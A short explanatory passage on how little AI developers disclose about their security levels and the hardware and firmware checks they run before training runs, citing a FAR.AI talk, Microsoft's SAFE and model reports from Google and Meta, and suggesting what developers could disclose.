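Outsiders can hardly tell which level a developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, and that some may have begun work on SL4, but says nobody states this publicly. Even if the estimate is right, it reveals little about hardware checks, because each level also covers staff, software and buildings, among other things.

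Microsoft's account of SAFE shows that two large AI developers want independent reviews of component firmware. These reviews cover a product, not a particular cluster, so they don't show what either company tests before its own training runs. Google's Gemini report and Meta's Llama 3 report disclose more about hardware, but their figures cover accidental faults.

Developers have good reason to keep their exact tests secret, because an attacker who knew the inputs and timing could design a Trojan to stay inactive during testing. Developers could still disclose how many machines they inspected before training, who inspected them, what kinds of tampering the inspection could have detected, and whether it found any.
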